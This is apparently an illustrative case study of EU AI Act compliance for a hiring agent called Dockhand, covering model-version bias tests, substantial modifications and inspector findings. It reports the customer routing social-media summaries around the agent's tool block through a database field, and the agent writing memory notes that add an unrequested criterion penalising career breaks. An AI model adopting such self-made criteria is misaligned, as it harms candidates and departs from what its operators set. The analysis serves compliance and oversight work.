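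| Women missed | 43 (9.0%) | 48 (10.0%) | 38 (7.9%) |
| Men missed | 53 (7.4%) | 36 (5.0%) | 52 (7.2%) |
| Gap | 1.6 points | 5.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Candidates who change halves | – | 190 (7.9%) | 142 (5.9%) |

Veldkamp rejects version 4.2 and adopts version 4.3, which also passes the remaining tests. Version 4.3 needs no new conformity assessment because it stays within the plan.

**Who must act:** Veldkamp updates the technical file and sends its customers the new error rates. Ostra only has to read them.

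Version 4.2 is the most accurate of the three overall, so a provider that measured only overall accuracy would have chosen it. If version 4.3 had also failed, Veldkamp would have had about ten weeks to find another solution. A new prompt might have closed the gap, but the plan doesn't allow changing the prompt and the model together, so Veldkamp would have had to assess that combination as an unplanned change.

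### Event 2: the customer adds a social media search

Ostra's IT department builds a tool that searches social media for each candidate and summarises what it finds. Dockhand's software blocks the connection because the tool is not on its list. The department then writes the summaries into a notes field in the applicant database, which Dockhand reads. Three weeks later, a recruiter sees that Dockhand's reasons for ranking a candidate low mention the candidate's posts about a trade union.

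Veldkamp and Ostra rerun 400 recent applications, half of them from suitable candidates. Dockhand misses 17 of the 200 suitable candidates (8.5%) without the summaries and 31 (15.5%) with the summaries, which is well above the 10% limit. Staff also check 100 summaries by hand and find that 14 describe a different person with the same name.

**Decision:** This is a substantial modification because it raises the error rate above the assessed limit and the purpose statement says that Dockhand cannot search the internet. Ostra made the change, so it is now the provider of the modified agent.

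Ostra must either switch the search off or stop using the modified agent until it has carried out its own conformity assessment. It switches the search off and has recruiters reread all the applications they rejected during the three weeks. As the provider for that period, Ostra must also consider whether the use of the trade-union posts was a serious incident that it has to report. Veldkamp limits the application reader to named fields, reruns its tests and warns its other customers.

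Ostra's search tool is probably a high-risk system in its own right. The European Commission's examples of such systems include a background check that draws on candidates' social network history and gives them risk scores or alerts. Ostra's tool writes summaries instead of scores, but they serve the same purpose and influence who gets an interview. Ostra built the tool and put it into service, so it would be the tool's provider even if, as it could argue, it changed only its own database and not Dockhand.

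Switching the search off does not make the three weeks lawful, since Ostra used an unassessed system on real candidates.

### Event 3: six months of memory shift the ranking

After six months, Dockhand has stored 140 notes for Ostra. They pass every monthly check, but the gap for candidates with career breaks has grown five times in a row. A Veldkamp employee reads the notes and finds nine versions of the instruction "prefer candidates in continuous employment". Dockhand wrote them after recruiters moved candidates with career breaks down the list. None of the vacancies includes this preference.

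| | Empty memory | All 140 notes | Without the nine notes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable candidates missed | 96 (8.0%) | 102 (8.5%) | 97 (8.1%) | 10% |
| Missed, with a career break | 20 of 240 (8.3%) | 26 of 240 (10.8%) | 20 of 240 (8.3%) | – |
| Missed, without a career break | 76 of 960 (7.9%) | 76 of 960 (7.9%) | 77 of 960 (8.0%) | – |
| Gap | 0.4 points | 2.9 points | 0.3 points | 3 points |
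| Candidates who change halves | – | 110 (4.6%) | 70 (2.9%) | 5% |

The gap is only just within the limit. If Dockhand had missed one more candidate with a career break, the gap would have been 3.3 points.

Veldkamp treats the nine notes as outside the plan and deletes them, but does not carry out a new conformity assessment. Reasonable lawyers could contest this decision.

Veldkamp and Ostra must both act. Veldkamp searches its other customers' notes for the same problem, changes the software to reject any note that does not refer to a criterion in the vacancy, and then reruns the tests. Ostra has its recruiters reread the rejected applications from candidates with career breaks, and reminds the recruiters to use only the published criteria.

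One lawyer could argue that the plan already covered the notes. Veldkamp determined in advance how many notes Dockhand could store and how far they could shift the ranking, and Dockhand stayed within every limit. On this view there was no substantial modification, and Veldkamp could have kept the notes.

One could also argue that Dockhand needed a new assessment as soon as the notes began to affect the ranking. The plan allows notes that explain a criterion, but these notes added a new one. The European Commission makes a similar distinction for tools that write job descriptions. It exempts them if a recruiter sets the qualifications, but not if the AI generates them. That example is about classification, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

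Veldkamp's decision seems defensible. The nine notes do not fit the plan's description of memory, so they fall outside the plan even though the results pass its numerical limits. But that alone does not make them a substantial modification. Veldkamp never intended Dockhand to penalise career breaks, and the results stayed within the assessed thresholds. The decision is weakest on the word "affected", because a lawyer could argue that a gap that grows from 0.4 to 2.9 points affects compliance even if it stays below 3. If Veldkamp wanted to keep the notes, it should carry out a new assessment, because it would then be choosing the new criterion itself.

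### Mistakes an inspector would look for

The documents above contain several mistakes. The purpose statement covers three languages, but the test table has no results by language. If only 130 of the 2,400 applications were in French, Veldkamp would know little about how Dockhand treats French-speaking candidates in Belgium. Veldkamp should test Dockhand on more French applications or remove French from the statement.

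The name test compares men's names with women's, but it doesn't compare Dutch names with, for example, Moroccan or Polish ones. Recital 57, which the Commission's draft quotes, warns that hiring systems may perpetuate discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin as well as sex, age and disability. An inspector would expect a test for each of these grounds.

The test vacancies are also too easy. Half of the candidates are suitable, and Dockhand only has to put those candidates in the top half. If 300 people apply for five jobs and the recruiter invites the first 20, a suitable candidate in 40th place gets no interview but does not count as missed. Veldkamp should measure errors at the point where recruiters stop inviting people.

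Version 4.3 passed its tests with an empty memory, but customers use it with up to 200 notes. The monthly check would eventually cover version 4.3 with notes, but a customer could have been using it that way for weeks by then. Veldkamp should test each customer's notes with a new model before switching to it.

An inspector could find other mistakes by comparing the file with the companies' records:

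- The file contains the successful test of 3,000 runs but not the failed one.
- Veldkamp's demonstration video shows Dockhand ranking candidates for team leader, a job outside the stated purpose.
- The inventory still says that Dockhand reads "candidates' records", although Veldkamp limited it to named fields after the social media search.
- Ostra's logs show a recruiter rejecting 280 candidates in an hour. Reading that many applications at two minutes each would take more than nine hours, so she probably opened each one only to activate the "reject" button.
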